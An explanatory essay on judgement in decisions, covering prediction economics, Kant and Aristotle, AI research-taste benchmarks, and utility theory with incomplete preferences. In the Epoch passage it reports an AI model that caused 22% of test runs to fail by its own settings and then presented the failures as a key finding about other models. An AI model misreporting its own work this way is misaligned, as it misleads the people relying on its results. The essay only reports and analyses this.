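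Two things are complements if having more of one makes the other more valuable, and substitutes if it makes the other less valuable. Once thinking is worth the delay, prediction and judgement are complements here until *k* reaches about 0.94. If you know that the party will be loud, you don't need to think about quiet ones. Above 0.94, thinking is so easy that you would be willing to consider both loud and quiet parties even without a prediction. Making thinking easier still then helps you more without a prediction than with one, so the two become substitutes.

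Agrawal and colleagues prove that this pattern holds in general. In their abstract, they call prediction and judgement complements "as long as judgment is not too difficult". The top row of the table, at the other end of the range, shows a case where judgement is too difficult. Thinking takes so long that you never do it, and the prediction is worth nothing.

*Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a companion paper by the same three economists, considers judgement about hidden features of the risky action. If you have no prediction and plan to stay at home, only a hidden attraction, such as an old friend on the guest list, will change your mind. Once a prediction has persuaded you to go, only a hidden drawback will keep you at home. Better prediction therefore makes judgement less valuable for spotting hidden opportunities and more valuable for spotting hidden costs.

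### More states

With more possible states, judgement without prediction loses most of its value. Suppose there are ten equally likely kinds of party, each with an even chance of being worth 10 or 0 to you. Without a prediction, going is worthwhile only if you would enjoy at least seven of the ten, which has a 17% chance of being true. Even if thinking about all ten took no effort, your average would rise only from 6 to 6.24. With a perfect prediction, your average would still be 8, and you would have to think about only one kind.

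Agrawal and colleagues assume that a machine can recognise some states exactly but cannot tell the others apart. In those other states, the decision-maker takes the safe action. Judgement becomes more valuable as the machine learns to recognise more states. If the world becomes more complicated and the machine does not improve, it recognises the actual state less often, and both prediction and judgement lose value.

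They conclude that the most complex tasks may be easier to automate than simpler ones. Programmers can automate the most common situations, because people have already worked out what to do in them, and the rarest, because nobody knows of anything better than a default. People's judgement is most useful in between, in situations that a machine can recognise but that nobody has yet evaluated.

### How the account has changed

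*The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) divides judgement into opportunity judgement, the ability to notice a chance to improve something, and payoff judgement, the ability to know which action to take in a given state. A doctor uses payoff judgement to identify a treatment once they have a diagnosis. In the paper's model, a tool such as AI always makes opportunity judgement more valuable, because people who notice more chances use the tool more often. It makes payoff judgement more valuable only if people with the tool don't reduce their own effort so much that they succeed less often.

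This changes what they mean by judgement. In 2018 it meant discovering how much an outcome is worth. In the 2025 model, the gain from a success is a fixed number, and payoff judgement is the probability of being able to obtain it. A doctor who cannot identify a treatment lacks medical knowledge, but may know very well how much the patient's recovery is worth. The newer model therefore describes skill in using predictions, and it assumes the valuation that the older one was meant to explain.

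The three economists also argue that better tools may make full automation less attractive, because a fully automatic system needs its judgement fixed in advance and so adapts less well than a person. Suppose a person detects a further improvement 80% of the time, and the machine is 10% worse at both kinds of judgement. If both carry out the work equally well and at no cost, the machine produces only 58% as much value, because the work stops the first time it fails to detect an improvement.

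The argument depends on the assumption that the machine's judgement is worse. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) objects that AI agents are acquiring both kinds of judgement as they become able to keep learning, and that Agrawal and colleagues do not explain what determines which work goes to people and which to machines. Goldfarb concedes in an interview (Justified Posteriors, *Avi Goldfarb on Prediction Machines, O-Ring Tasks*) that he had not anticipated how quickly language and coding would become prediction problems.

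Gans's 2026 paper compares two places to put the valuation in an AI system. A bank could train its detector to treat a missed fraud as worse than an offended customer, or train it only to estimate probabilities and apply the costs afterwards. Gans proves that, under certain conditions, the second method never does worse, whatever the costs turn out to be. If the costs are part of the training objective, training may reward fine distinctions less, so the detector might give a 10% probability of fraud to payments that it could have separated into 2% and 18% groups. No later choice of cut-off can separate those groups, which would have saved the two banks $1.45 and $0.80 a payment.

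In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) found this effect in two real applications. In both, ignoring the user's objective in training and adjusting the predictions afterwards gave better results, even as measured by that objective. Gans's proof does not cover every case, since some ways of weighting errors can make training reward fine distinctions more. Putting the preferences into training can also be better if people find it too hard to work out the right cut-off from a probability. Still, both papers suggest that engineers can often get better decisions by building the predictor and the valuation separately.

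### Is valuation just more fact-finding?

In the party example, you already like or dislike loud parties, and thinking only reveals which. This makes judgement look like a kind of fact-finding, which a machine might do too. In 2018, Agrawal and colleagues thought no machine could yet work out people's payoffs, but their companion paper described how one might learn them. Whenever a person overrules the machine, that decision becomes data for predicting what the person would do next time. They expected this to fail when events are rare, when people keep information private, and when workers don't want to train their own replacements.

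Goldfarb now says that, in principle, a machine with enough data can learn to predict judgement. But there may never be enough data, tastes can change, and nobody can observe what would have happened after a different choice. Goldfarb attributes the idea that machines can learn to predict judgement to Prat, although Prat wrote in a published comment that analysing big data cannot solve the problem of judgement.

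A system can weigh an uncertain valuation by probability, just as it would an uncertain fact. Suppose a system has to estimate how much its bank loses when it offends a customer. Based on the bank's past decisions, it estimates a 70% chance that the cost is $5 and a 30% chance that it is $20, which averages $9.50. Declining a payment with a 10% chance of fraud then has an expected cost of 0.9 × $9.50, or $8.55, against $10 for approving it, so the system should decline. If it could ask the bank first and the answer was $20, it would approve the payment instead and save $8. Asking is therefore worth 0.3 × $8, or $2.40.

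Much of what people call judgement is therefore a search for facts about what they want. But sometimes those facts may not exist yet. For example, the governors of Prat's university may never have settled how much they care about graduates who give it money compared with graduates who do good elsewhere. A machine might predict what they would decide after a long debate, but it would be predicting a valuation they had not yet made.

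### Predicting a valuation and adopting it

A system can correctly predict that offending a customer will lose the bank $20 without counting that loss against a decision. Prat notes that fraudsters adapt to a bank's detection system. A fraudster who knew the second bank's figures could work out its 16.7% cut-off and make a stolen-card payment look just safe enough to pass. A rival bank might welcome offended customers because some will open accounts there. All three could agree about every probability and about everything the bank values, yet each would want a different decision.

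In the influence diagram, a predicted valuation goes in another oval, labelled "what an offended customer costs the bank". It affects the choice only if an arrow connects it to the diamond, which scores the outcomes. The analyst also has to decide whose costs the diamond includes, since the fraudster could use the same ovals and score the outcomes differently.

The system could try to predict this too, and might conclude that its designers want it to serve the bank. But this is another fact about people, which the fraudster might also know. Blackburn's tortoise could accept each such fact and still do nothing. The series of predictions ends only when some process uses one of them to select an action. That process might be a line of code that declines a payment whenever approving it has the higher expected cost to the bank. The code does not need to care about the bank or believe that its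 losses matter.

A system can act on a prediction without weighing costs. It might predict what an experienced clerk would do with a payment, and then do the same. The clerk's valuations would affect the result, although the system never calculated them. If the bank instead used the same prediction only as an exercise for a trainee, the system would not approve or decline any payment, because it would not be following the rule "do what the clerk would do".

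Such a rule determines whose wishes the predictions serve. This makes it important even though it is short and nearly all the work of deciding well can go into the predictions, including predictions of what people want. Someone who thinks valuation is only fact-finding could overlook this and call the rule trivial compared with everything the system has to learn. In practice, Goldfarb warns, a company that buys an AI system lets the seller decide, in part, what matters. It should therefore work out which outcomes it wants before it talks to any sellers, or they will persuade it to want the outcomes they prefer.

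## Is good judgement more than knowing many facts and rules?

A baker asks how to thicken frosting that keeps sliding off cupcakes. The right answer is to let the cupcakes cool, because they are still too warm to frost. The example comes from Ai2's *XYBench*, a set of more than 8,000 questions that tests whether AI assistants notice such misconceptions. An assistant could know that frosting melts on a warm cake, and a dozen ways to thicken it, and still reply with a recipe for thicker frosting. Knowing how much the baker values neat cupcakes, which is judgement in the sense of valuation, wouldn't help either. The assistant needs discernment to see that the temperature of the cakes is the fact that matters.

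Giving the assistant another rule, such as "check the temperature before discussing the frosting", would not remove the need for judgement. The next baker will have a different problem, and somebody has to recognise which rule applies to it.

### Kant's regress

In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (A132–134), Immanuel Kant described judgement as the ability to tell whether a case falls under a given rule. Suppose a hospital has the rule "treat suspected sepsis at once". A doctor still has to decide whether a feverish patient is a suspected case. A second rule might say to suspect sepsis when fever comes with confusion and fast breathing, but the doctor must then decide whether the patient's vague answers count as confusion. A third rule defining confusion would also have to be applied, so if applying a rule always required another rule, nobody could ever apply one.

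Kant concluded that judgement is a special talent that people can practise but not teach. A doctor, a judge or a statesman may know many excellent rules well enough to teach them and still apply them badly. Kant's doctor is ready to act but cannot tell which rule fits, unlike Blackburn's lecturer, who accepts every premise and does not act.

The argument shows that at some point a person must apply a rule without consulting another, but not that this step can't be explained or that a machine can't do it. The two-square vacuum cleaner applies "if the square is dirty, suck" without any rule for recognising dirt, because its sensor responds to dirt. An engineer could describe the sensor with a rule, such as "it switches on above a certain reading", but the sensor doesn't use that description to work. So judgement can't consist only of rules that someone consults, though it may follow a pattern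 that a rule could describe.

### Practical wisdom and the missing code

Aristotle called good judgement about how to act practical wisdom, and he thought it required knowledge of particular things as well as general truths. Someone who knows that light meat is healthy, but not which meats are light, will do less for a patient's health than someone who knows only that chicken is good for you. He observed that young people can be excellent at geometry but are seldom practically wise, because practical wisdom takes experience. He also thought that any general law will go wrong in some cases its author did not foresee. In those cases, he said, a fair judge decides as the lawmaker would have if present. He compared this to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to fit the stone.

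John McDowell drew a stronger conclusion in his 1979 essay "Virtue and Reason". He argued that however carefully someone wrote down what virtue requires, applying the code mechanically would in some cases strike them as wrong, even though they had not changed their mind. The lecturer who promised to return papers tomorrow, for example, needs an exception to "Keep your promises" if a student collapses in the corridor. If the exception is for emergencies, the lecturer must then decide whether a student's panic about an exam is one. According to McDowell, a virtuous person settles such cases by seeing what matters in them, without having a complete list of exceptions in mind.

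McDowell thought it was a prejudice to assume that anyone who judges consistently must be following a formula, even an unconscious one. He used an example from Wittgenstein, in which a pupil who has learned to add 2 writes 998, 1,000, 1,004, 1,008, and sincerely thinks this is going on in the same way. Any formula we gave the pupil could be misunderstood too. If a formula doesn't guarantee the next step even in arithmetic, we shouldn't demand one before we call a moral judgement rational.

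Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith objected in 2000 that people learn a word like "fair" from a limited number of examples and then largely agree about new ones. This agreement would be inexplicable if fair cases had no pattern in common. I think this is right, but McDowell's view doesn't require him to deny every pattern.

He can say that only people who share certain concerns can see the pattern, and that it is too complicated for anyone to write out as instructions for an outsider. This weaker claim is plausible, and it leaves open whether a machine could learn the pattern from the same examples.

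### Learning without a further rule

Kant himself said that examples sharpen judgement, and a learning program shows how they might do so. Developers give the program thousands of photographs of moles that doctors have labelled cancerous or harmless. It estimates a probability of cancer for each photograph, and a training algorithm slightly adjusts the numbers inside the program to bring the estimate closer to the label. Eventually the program can sort new photographs. It doesn't use a definition of a cancerous mole, so it needs no second rule for applying one. Its arithmetic does follow rules, but the circuits carry out each step without having to judge whether a rule applies, so Kant's regress of rules for applying rules doesn't start.

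An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from examples. Narla and colleagues at Stanford reported in 2018 that their program was more likely to call a mole cancerous if the photograph included a ruler. Doctors tend to measure the moles that worry them, so rulers appeared more often in the training photographs of cancerous moles. A dermatologist would ignore the ruler, because the question is whether the mole itself looks cancerous.

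### Reckoning and judgement

The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith would regard the ruler as a symptom of a deeper problem. In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he says that present computers do only "reckoning", which is calculation with symbols, however powerful, where what the symbols refer to makes no difference to the system. He uses "judgement" to mean dispassionate thought that suits the situation and rests on ethical commitment and responsibility. A system with judgement must distinguish its representation of a thing from the thing itself, and defer to the thing when the two conflict. It must also care about what its symbols refer to, a requirement Cantwell Smith took from the philosopher John Haugeland, who had complained that computers "don't give a damn".

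If "judgement" includes caring by definition, a system that doesn't care lacks judgement however well it chooses, and no experiment could show otherwise. But Cantwell Smith's demand that a system care also suggests that an indifferent system will make errors when its records don't match the world, and researchers can look for such errors.

The research group Epoch AI tried to automate its own work by giving six AI models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In a pilot experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had to test other models. According to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), it allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs could not return any answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do, although the limit it had set caused them.

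This is the kind of error Cantwell Smith's view predicts, but it doesn't show that caring would prevent it. Scientists who care deeply about their subject also mistake faults in their equipment for discoveries, and a developer could train a model to investigate blank answers without making it care about anything. If such errors disappear from later models, Cantwell Smith will have to say either that the models have begun to care or that good reckoning gives the same results. If he says the latter, caring will be necessary for judgement only by his definition. He could still argue that a judge who sends people to prison ought to be someone who can take responsibility for it, but that would be a reason to choose such a judge whether or not another kind would discern more.

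### What a multiplier of 2.3 means

If discernment is a skill, one way to measure it is to compare a system's verdicts with those of experienced people. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. On 92 pairs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers' collective preference 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for a human researcher and 50% for guessing. But experts can share the same mistakes, so a more convincing test is to act on a system's choices and see how they turn out.

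In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) did this for experiments in AI research. They keep their eight tasks secret so that models can't learn the answers in advance, but they published one they had decided not to use. In that task, the researcher chooses 500 million tokens (words or parts of words) from about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages. A small language model then trains on the selection, and the score is how well it predicts unseen text, with each language counting equally. The raw text is full of menus, cookie notices and spam, and contains over a hundred times as much Chinese as Zulu.

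The model under test describes an experiment in words, and a separate AI system writes all the code, runs it on a single processor and reports the result. The model then decides what to try next. A run ends after 40 hours of processor time or 120 hours overall. The model sees its score on one set of data, but the final score comes from another set that it never sees.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to do the same work under the same limits. They first paid each expert to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours, and barred them from using AI to design experiments or interpret the results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline.

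They then compared how much processor time the baseline and a model needed to reach the same score. If the expert finished with a score after 40 hours and the model first reached it after 20, the model's multiplier is 2. If the model finished with a lower score, one the expert had passed after 10 hours, its multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25. Averaged over runs and tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, roughly equivalent to doing the expert's 40 hours of work in 17. The figure measures speed, so it doesn't mean the final results were 2.3 times as good. It is also imprecise because there were so few tasks, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Even at the low end of that range, the model was faster than the best expert. Opus 5.5 refused one task, but excluding that task for everyone hardly changed the result.

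Some of this skill is prediction, since a researcher who can predict an experiment's result does not need to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from each experiment's description and the earlier results. Newer models did better, and the best have closed about half the gap between the accuracy of simply repeating the last score and the highest accuracy that chance variation allows.

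The strongest experts were still better than Claude Fable 5.1 at deciding whether a result meant anything. They first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check for luck. Its estimated multiplier was still about 1.7, with an interval that includes 1, so it may have made up for this weakness elsewhere. This means a single number for research judgement may not reveal a serious weakness in one part of it.

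None of the 540 final submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a newly invented component. Most of the better ones combined known methods. But none of the experts' submissions contained one either, so a lack of originality doesn't distinguish the models from the experts on these tasks.

### Choosing means and settling aims

Epoch AI's results from the following month look much worse for the models. Hong (2026) tested six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

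The two evaluations tested different things. In TasteVal, the aim is fixed and a score after each experiment shows whether the last choice helped. Someone who has to pick out the key findings of a study gets no such score, and must first decide what would make a finding important. In *TastyBench*, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) call the choice of a problem strategic taste and the design of experiments tactical taste. Aristotle similarly distinguished cleverness, the ability to hit whatever target one has set, from practical wisdom, which also needs a good target. TasteVal measures cleverness in this sense. Aristotle thought cleverness was admirable if the target was good and mere cunning if it was bad, and that a good target came from a person's character.

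Jaffe and Sherburn tested how much the visible score matters by hiding it in four tasks and not telling the models how it was calculated. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop could be chance, and the comparison puts the model at a disadvantage because the experts had seen their scores. Opus 5.0 responded by building its own tests, often from public data that it guessed was similar to the hidden data. Jaffe and Sherburn had still chosen the aim, and the model was working out how to achieve it.

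Hall and Myers (2026) made a more direct comparison in political science. For *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, they asked 19 models to propose studies of American politics, each with a question and a method. Doctoral students and AI graders compared the proposals with condensed versions of highly cited papers by James Snyder, a leading political economist, without knowing which were which. The graders preferred GPT-4's methods to Snyder's only 9% of the time, but they preferred the methods of almost all the leading 2026 models to his. But they found many of the models' questions substantially less valuable than Snyder's.

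Models can struggle with means as well as aims. Hong and colleagues found that models could suggest promising directions for research but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave models the fixed aim of inventing a training method as good as a recent human one the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. Inventing a new means seems to be quite a different skill from choosing among known ones.

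Many aims are also means to something else. A laboratory that wants cheaper models can treat the choice of web text to train on as an aim or as a step toward lower costs. A system that picks good problems for the laboratory is still choosing means, and the laboratory could in principle check those choices by measuring how much money they save. It can't do this when people disagree about what the research is for.

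Hall and Myers may have run into this difficulty, because their human graders did not agree consistently about which questions were better. They suggest that the quality of a political question may not be a meaningful target, in which case the models have not missed anything real. The graders might equally have valued different things. Baig and colleagues got substantial agreement about research proposals, but only after researchers had discussed their disagreements and revised their scores, and after discarding weakly held judgements. During the discussion, some researchers may have noticed considerations they had missed, which would be discernment, or the researchers may have persuaded one another to value the same things.

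## Does choosing require a single numerical score?

If the graders who could not agree on which political question was more valuable had money for only one study, they would still have to choose a question, and they could do so without giving either one a number. But decision theorists usually describe a rational agent as one that takes the option with the highest expected utility, and some writers on AI argue that any other agent will needlessly lose things it wants.

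### What the utility theorem proves

A traveller would rather spend the weekend on the coast than in the city, and rather in the city than at home. This ranking contains no numbers. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that numbers can represent such preferences, including preferences between lotteries over the outcomes, if they meet four conditions:

- Completeness: of any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent, which means finding them exactly equally good.
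- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- Independence: an agent that prefers X to Y also prefers a coin toss between X and Z to a coin toss between Y and Z, whatever Z is. The same goes for any other odds.
- Continuity: if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, a lottery between X and Z is better than Y when X is likely enough, and worse than Y when Z is likely enough. No outcome is so bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else.

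An agent meets all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has the higher expected utility. The zero and unit of the utility scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature.

If the coast has a utility of 1 and home has a utility of 0, the city has a utility of 0.7 when the traveller finds it exactly as good as a lottery with a 70% chance of the coast and a 30% chance of home.

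This number also determines choices the traveller has not yet faced. One ticket gives an even chance of the coast or the city, and another gives an 80% chance of the coast and a 20% chance of home. By Independence, the traveller can replace the city in the first ticket with the equally good lottery. The first ticket is then as good as an 85% chance of the coast and a 15% chance of home, so it is better than the second. The proof of the theorem converts every lottery in this way into a chance of the best outcome against the worst.

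The traveller may never have thought of the number 0.7. According to the encyclopedia article *Decision Theory*, rational people only act as if they maximise expected utility, and need not have the concept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains that one can take utilities as basic and derive preferences from them, or do the reverse. If preferences are basic, the city's utility of 0.7 is derived from the traveller's preferences, so it doesn't explain why the traveller prefers the city to home.

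People can also have definite preferences that no utility function fits. In a problem devised by the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer $1 million for certain to a lottery that gives $1 million with probability 89%, $5 million with probability 10% and nothing with probability 1%. They also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. In each choice, both options share an 89% chance of the same outcome, which is $1 million in the first choice and nothing in the second. The two choices are otherwise identical. Under Independence, the shared part should make no difference. These people can rank the options and act on the ranking, but they aren't maximising expected utility.

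### The dean's three contracts

One argument for the four conditions is that anyone who violates them can lose money and gain nothing. Johan Gustafsson's 2022 book *Money-Pump Arguments* begins with a story set in 1955. You have an offer of a full professorship at $5,000. You would prefer an assistant professorship at $6,000 because it pays much more, so you give the dean $20 to exchange the contracts. You prefer an associate professorship at $5,500 to that, because it has more prestige for slightly less money, so you pay another $20. For the same reason, you prefer the full professorship to the associate one, and you pay a third $20. You now have your original contract and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the same trades.

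You could avoid this by looking ahead. If you know you would make the third exchange, you can see that the second one leads back to the full professorship with less money. You would rather remain an assistant professor, so you stop after the first exchange.

Gustafsson therefore designed a scheme that works on people who look ahead. Suppose the dean first offers to let you keep the full professorship and go away if you pay him $20. If you refuse, he will offer the associate professorship, and if you refuse that, the assistant professorship. You can predict that you would accept the last offer, since you prefer it to the full professorship, and that you would accept the second offer, since you prefer it to the last. Your choice now is therefore between the full professorship minus $20 and the associate professorship. You prefer the first, so you pay, although you could have kept the full professorship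 for free by refusing all three offers.

The argument assumes that you care only about the contracts and the money. If the exchanges themselves can count as valuable, some utility function fits any behaviour. The argument also doesn't show that an agent with cyclic preferences will change them. In AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), Katja Grace writes that the agent would have to detect the problem, face a large enough risk of loss, see the loss as a reason to change, and be able to alter its own preferences. She concludes that there is some pressure toward consistency, but that it may often be too weak to matter. That pressure doesn't come only from swindlers, since two people who want to go to different places and keep taking the wheel from each other will also waste petrol.

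### Gaps in a ranking

Few people defend cyclic preferences, but many doubt Completeness. In 1962, the mathematician Robert Aumann called it "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms. Suppose you could be a professor or play the cello in an orchestra, and after long thought you prefer neither. If you were indifferent, meaning you judged the two jobs exactly equally good, adding $100 to the professor's salary would make you prefer that job. If you still have no preference after the raise, your preferences are incomplete.

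You prefer the better-paid professorship (A+) to the ordinary one (A), but you don't rank either against the orchestra job (B). A single utility function can't represent these preferences. If B's number is neither higher nor lower than A+'s, the two must be equal, and the same is true of B and A. A+ and A would then have equal numbers, but A+ must have a higher one because you prefer it.

A set of utility functions can represent incomplete preferences. Some of the functions give music a high value and others a low one, and you prefer one option to another only if every function ranks it higher. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe--Aumann Representation* (2026) proves a result of this kind, though the set may have to be infinite.

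A person's preferences have a gap only if comparing two options would produce no ranking. Gustafsson points out that a person can have a preference without having compared the options, just as a calculator can add any two numbers without storing every sum. People do seem to have such gaps. Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, found that when people's choices in an experiment did not fit expected utility, flexible models that assume complete preferences often failed to explain them too.

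Gaps in your preferences can also lead to a loss. Suppose you hold A+ and someone offers you B for it. You don't prefer A+ to B, so you may accept. They then offer you A for B, and you may accept again. You now have the job you started with at $100 less. Your preferences allowed both trades, though they didn't require them as they did in the example with the dean.

You can avoid the loss by never choosing an option worse than one you have already declined. Once you have given up A+ for B, you refuse A. This doesn't require you to act against any preference, because you never preferred A to B. You do need to remember what you declined, and to have enough foresight to avoid positions where every remaining option is worse than something you gave up.

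### Are there coherence theorems?

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley used this rule against a common claim about advanced AI, that "coherence theorems" show an agent must either act as an expected utility maximiser or risk following a dominated strategy. A dominated strategy leaves the agent worse off in some way it cares about and better off in none. Thornley argued that there are no such theorems. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives the conditions under which a utility function exists, but it does not involve losses. "Dutch book" arguments prove that a bookmaker can guarantee a loss for anyone whose probabilities are inconsistent, but they restrict beliefs, not preferences. The complete class theorem does connect expected utility with avoiding dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

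Some critics thought the dispute was about the word "coherence". One offered a short proof about an agent that names a price for every switch between two situations. If no series of switches can return the agent to its starting situation with less money, its preferences contain no three-step cycle. Thornley accepted the proof but replied that it rules out only cycles. An agent with a price for every switch already has no gaps in its preferences.

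Gustafsson's book contains a more serious defence of Completeness. When you hold B and can have A, it is too late to have A+. Gustafsson regards the lost A+ as a sunk cost, and thinks that only the options still available should guide your choice. Taking A is then not irrational, so the mistake must have been to give up A+ when you might end up with A. A careful person with gaps would avoid such risks, but Gustafsson shows that this care can be expensive. Suppose you have the professorship and will hear four offers in turn, and accepting any of them ends the matter:

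1. Pay $100 and keep the professorship.
2. Pay $200 and keep the professorship.
3. Take the orchestra job.
4. Take the orchestra job at $100 less.

If you refuse all four offers, you keep the professorship and pay nothing. But you might accept or refuse the fourth, so refusing the third risks leaving you with the worse orchestra contract. It also can't lead to anything you prefer to the better contract, so you would accept the third offer. At the second offer, you would then be choosing between paying $200 and joining the orchestra, and you might choose either. Refusing the first offer therefore risks a $200 payment and can't lead to anything you prefer to paying $100, so you accept the first offer and pay the $100.

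Thornley's rule removes these risks. You would refuse the fourth offer because you had already declined the same job at better pay, and the second because you had already declined to pay only $100. Gustafsson considers a similar rule, that you keep to a plan unless you prefer to abandon it, and objects that it isn't irrational to abandon a plan when you have no preference either way. Thornley can accept this, because the claim about AI is about what advanced agents will do, not what rationality requires of them. An agent that remembers what it declined avoids the loss whether or not it has a reason to remember. This answers the claim that capable agents must have complete preferences, but it doesn't show that developers will build agents with gaps in their preferences.

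John Wentworth and David Lorell defended the claim in another way in *Why Not Subagents?*. Wentworth had earlier described an agent that always keeps whichever pizza it has, anchovy or mushroom, rather than trade it for the other. He had thought nothing was wrong with such an agent, but changed his mind. Suppose an agent has no preference between A and B. It holds A and can trade it for B, then trade B for A+, a better version of A. If it accepts only what it prefers to its current holding, it refuses B and never gets A+. Wentworth and Lorell argued that such agents will tend to commit themselves to certain trades, and that these commitments will fill the gaps in their preferences. Thornley blamed the missed gain on the agent's rule for refusing trades, since an agent that foresees both trades can plan to make them. A short-sighted agent would still miss the gain, so the dispute depends partly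 on how far ahead real systems plan.

Sami Petersen worked out Thornley's side formally in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). Petersen's agent looks at the plans that are acceptable when it chooses, and follows one that was never worse than any of the others. Petersen proves that an agent which applies this rule by reasoning backwards from the end neither accepts a sure loss nor passes up a sure gain, even when outcomes are uncertain. The journal *Theory and Decision* has since accepted Petersen's paper *Dynamic Choice without the Completeness Axiom*.

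Such an agent may also gradually start acting as if its preferences were complete. After giving up A+ for B, it always refuses A, as if it preferred B to A. Thornley's proposal for AI systems that let people shut them down relies on lasting gaps in preference. Petersen replies with the example of a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare hay with water. Once it starts walking toward the hay, we can predict where it will stop, but it picked that direction arbitrarily and could have picked the other. Petersen also proves that, for agents that meet options they had not foreseen, some options always remain unranked, however many choices the agent makes. One critic objected that the gaps close at the start, when the agent picks its plan.

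### Gaps and gambles

Avoiding sure losses doesn't settle how an agent with gaps in its preferences should gamble. Suppose someone tosses a coin to decide which of two sealed envelopes gets the professor's contract and which gets the cellist's, then adds $100 to the left envelope. The left envelope seems better, because it offers the same chance of each job and extra money. But you have no preference between the professorship plus $100 and the orchestra job, or between the orchestra job plus $100 and the professorship. So however the coin landed, you don't prefer what is in the left envelope.

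The philosopher Caspar Hare, who devised a case like this, thought you should take the extra money. In *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, Bales, Cohen and Handfield think you may take either envelope. They also complain that orthodox decision theory treats people with gaps in their preferences as irrational and so gives them no advice, although such gaps are common.

Using a set of utility functions favours Hare's answer, but it has the odd consequence that a lottery can beat a certain outcome even when none of its prizes does. Suppose you score jobs separately for music and scholarship, and prefer one job to another only if it is better on both. A coin toss between a job that scores 4 and 0 and one that scores 0 and 4 averages 2 on each, so you prefer it to a job that certainly scores 1 and 1, even though you prefer neither of the jobs you might win to that one. In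 *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023), Harvey Lederman proves that Independence conflicts with the principle that a better lottery must contain at least one prize better than some prize in the other. He suggests keeping the principle and giving up Independence.

### Choosing without one score

Herbert Simon, an economist and a pioneer of artificial intelligence, argued in the 1950s that people seldom have the time or knowledge to compare every option. Instead, they often "satisfice", or take the first option that is good enough. Someone selling a house might decide that $15,000 is acceptable and sell to the first buyer who offers it. A chess player who wants to win can play the first winning move they find in the endgame table.

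A satisficer needs a standard, an order in which to search, and a plan for when nothing meets the standard. Simon suggested that people lower their standards when good options are hard to find and raise them when they are easy to find. A standard can have several parts. The seller might want $15,000 and a buyer who will wait until June, without deciding how many dollars a week's delay is worth. The order of search can also affect the choice, since two sellers with the same standard may sell to different people only because different buyers called first.

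Some economists reply that a satisficer is really maximising utility once we count the cost of searching. That may describe a seller who estimates what later buyers would offer and stops when waiting isn't worthwhile. But a seller who simply accepts $15,000 has not made this calculation, which needs more information than the original choice did.

An agent with ranked goals compares options on its most important goal and considers the next goal only to break ties. A taxi might choose the route with the lowest risk of a crash, and look at travel time only when two routes are equally safe. It has to rank safety above time, but it doesn't have to decide how much extra risk is acceptable to save a minute. With a finite list of routes, an observer could number them from best to worst. If risk and time can take any value in a range, no numerical score can match the taxi's ranking, as the economist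 Gérard Debreu showed in 1954. Each level of risk would need its own stretch of the number line, so that the routes at that level could be ordered by time. Each stretch would contain a fraction that is in no other stretch, but there are more levels of risk than fractions.

The taxi would also accept an hour's delay to reduce the risk of a crash by one in a billion. Travel time would hardly ever matter, because two options would rarely have exactly the same risk. A designer could treat all risks below some level as equal, but the taxi would then be satisficing on safety before it considered time.

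Amartya Sen's approach lets an agent choose even when it cannot rank all its options. Sen distinguished an optimal option, which is at least as good as every other, from a maximal one, which no other option is better than, and argued that a maximal option is enough for choice. If A+ is better than A, but neither can be ranked against B, then no option is optimal, but A+ and B are both maximal. Sen applied the distinction to Buridan's ass, which starves because it can't choose between two haystacks. Even if the ass can't rank the haystacks, either is better than starving, so it should eat one of them.

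A maximiser in Sen's sense needs a partial ranking and a list of the available options. Removing an option from the list can make a bad choice acceptable. Once A+ is gone, no remaining option ranks above A, which is why each of the two trades seemed acceptable even though together they lowered the salary. Thornley's rule in effect keeps A+ on the list after the agent has declined it.

When two maximal options remain, the agent still has to take one. Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser called this "picking" in 1977, and distinguished it from choosing for a reason. A shopper who wants one of several identical cans of soup has no reason to take a particular can, but would rather have any of them than none. They suggested that the shopper's attention settles on one can, and that the others give no reason to reconsider. *Choices without preferences* (2025) develops a theory of rational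 but arbitrary choice for people with incomplete preferences, and uses it to explain well-known oddities in human decisions.

To pick a can of soup, you need only some way to break the tie, such as tossing a coin or taking the first can you notice. If you are choosing between the orchestra and the professorship and more offers may follow, you also need to remember which job you turned down, because a second arbitrary choice could leave you with a worse version of it.

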